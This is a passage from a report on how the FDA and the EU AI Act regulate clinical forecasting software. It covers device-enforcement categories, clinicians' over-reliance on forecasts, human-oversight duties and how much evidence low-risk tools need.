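| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future heart attacks and similar events, from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| The same events within the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
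| Sepsis, with an alarm | Regulates it as a device |
| Deterioration, from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Regulates it as a device |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from measurements such as daily heart rate | Regulates it as a device |

The two cases the FDA treats leniently don't strictly meet the conditions, because the software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. The FDA has decided not to enforce its rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA staff explained in a public presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the 24-hour heart forecast falls outside this policy because it fails the condition about independent review.

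Developers of trajectory tools may still struggle to tell whether the FDA will regulate their software as a device. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA hasn't said when a decision is "time-critical", so a forecast for the next month might or might not qualify. The FDA may also class repeated measurements as a "pattern", which makes the software a device. Hourly oxygen readings are a pattern, as are several tests for heart damage within 24 hours. Mrs Hall's yearly eGFR readings probably aren't, since the guidance allows unregulated software to interpret even daily blood tests in some cases.

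A doctor who can review the basis for a forecast may still not review it, or may review it badly. The heatmaps in the *JAMA* experiment and the pop-up notes in Montreal did not prevent this. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether they meet the condition. Developers should at least ask doctors to explain, without help, which data the forecast used and what would make it unreliable.

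### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act also relies on clinicians to catch errors, but it places duties on the developers of high-risk AI systems and the hospitals that use them. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

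These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include most medical devices.

The Act doesn't specify how many clinicians a developer must test. An override button would show that Mr Novak's doctor can reject a sepsis forecast, but developers need an experiment that measures over-reliance to show that she would reject a wrong one.

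### How much evidence a low-risk tool needs

Requiring a large trial for every tool would be unreasonable. Few developers could afford one the size of CONCERN's. A chart of Mrs Hall's past eGFR with a cautious forecast is unlikely to harm her, and her doctor has weeks to consider it. Strict rules could also delay useful software, leaving doctors with older scores that may never have been tested in a trial either.

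American policy has moved toward lighter regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner saying that the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects more products to reach the market without FDA review.

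The FDA also changed how much evidence about users a manufacturer must submit. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by FDA staff, describes the new system's three levels: a short summary, a written argument for why a new test isn't needed, and a full report with validation results. The maker of a simple blood lancet that resembles existing ones can submit the written argument. Changing an infusion pump's plain screen to a colour touchscreen requires the full report. The levels affect only what manufacturers submit, and manufacturers must still manage the risks of every device.

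This system seems sensible for lancets and pumps, but it may miss problems with forecasts. In one FDA example, a manufacturer that improves the algorithm in software for detecting gut lesions, without changing the screen, needs to submit only a short summary. Yet a new version of a forecasting model may make different mistakes, and clinicians who had learned when to distrust the old version may not recognise them. Even so, FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) predicts that more devices may need a validation study, because reviewers will now consider human factors in every submission.

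The stronger objection to requiring less evidence for low-risk tools is about how regulators decide which tools are low-risk. The FDA gives a lot of weight to urgency, but decisions that aren't urgent can also lead to deaths. It is lenient about forecasts of death after a lung transplant because doctors use them for planning. But a pessimistic forecast could lead a doctor to advise against the transplant, and the patient might then die of lung disease. Her death wouldn't count as an error, because the model predicts survival after a transplant and she never had one.

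Regulators and hospitals should also consider what treatment a doctor might withhold because of a forecast. If the forecast would probably lead only to an extra blood test or an earlier appointment, a silent run and a well-designed user test may be enough to start using it cautiously while monitoring for delays and false alarms. If a doctor might withhold radiotherapy, ECMO or a transplant, the developers should first compare patients' outcomes with and without the forecast. Until they have done so, a hospital could use the forecast as a reason to add care but not to reduce it.
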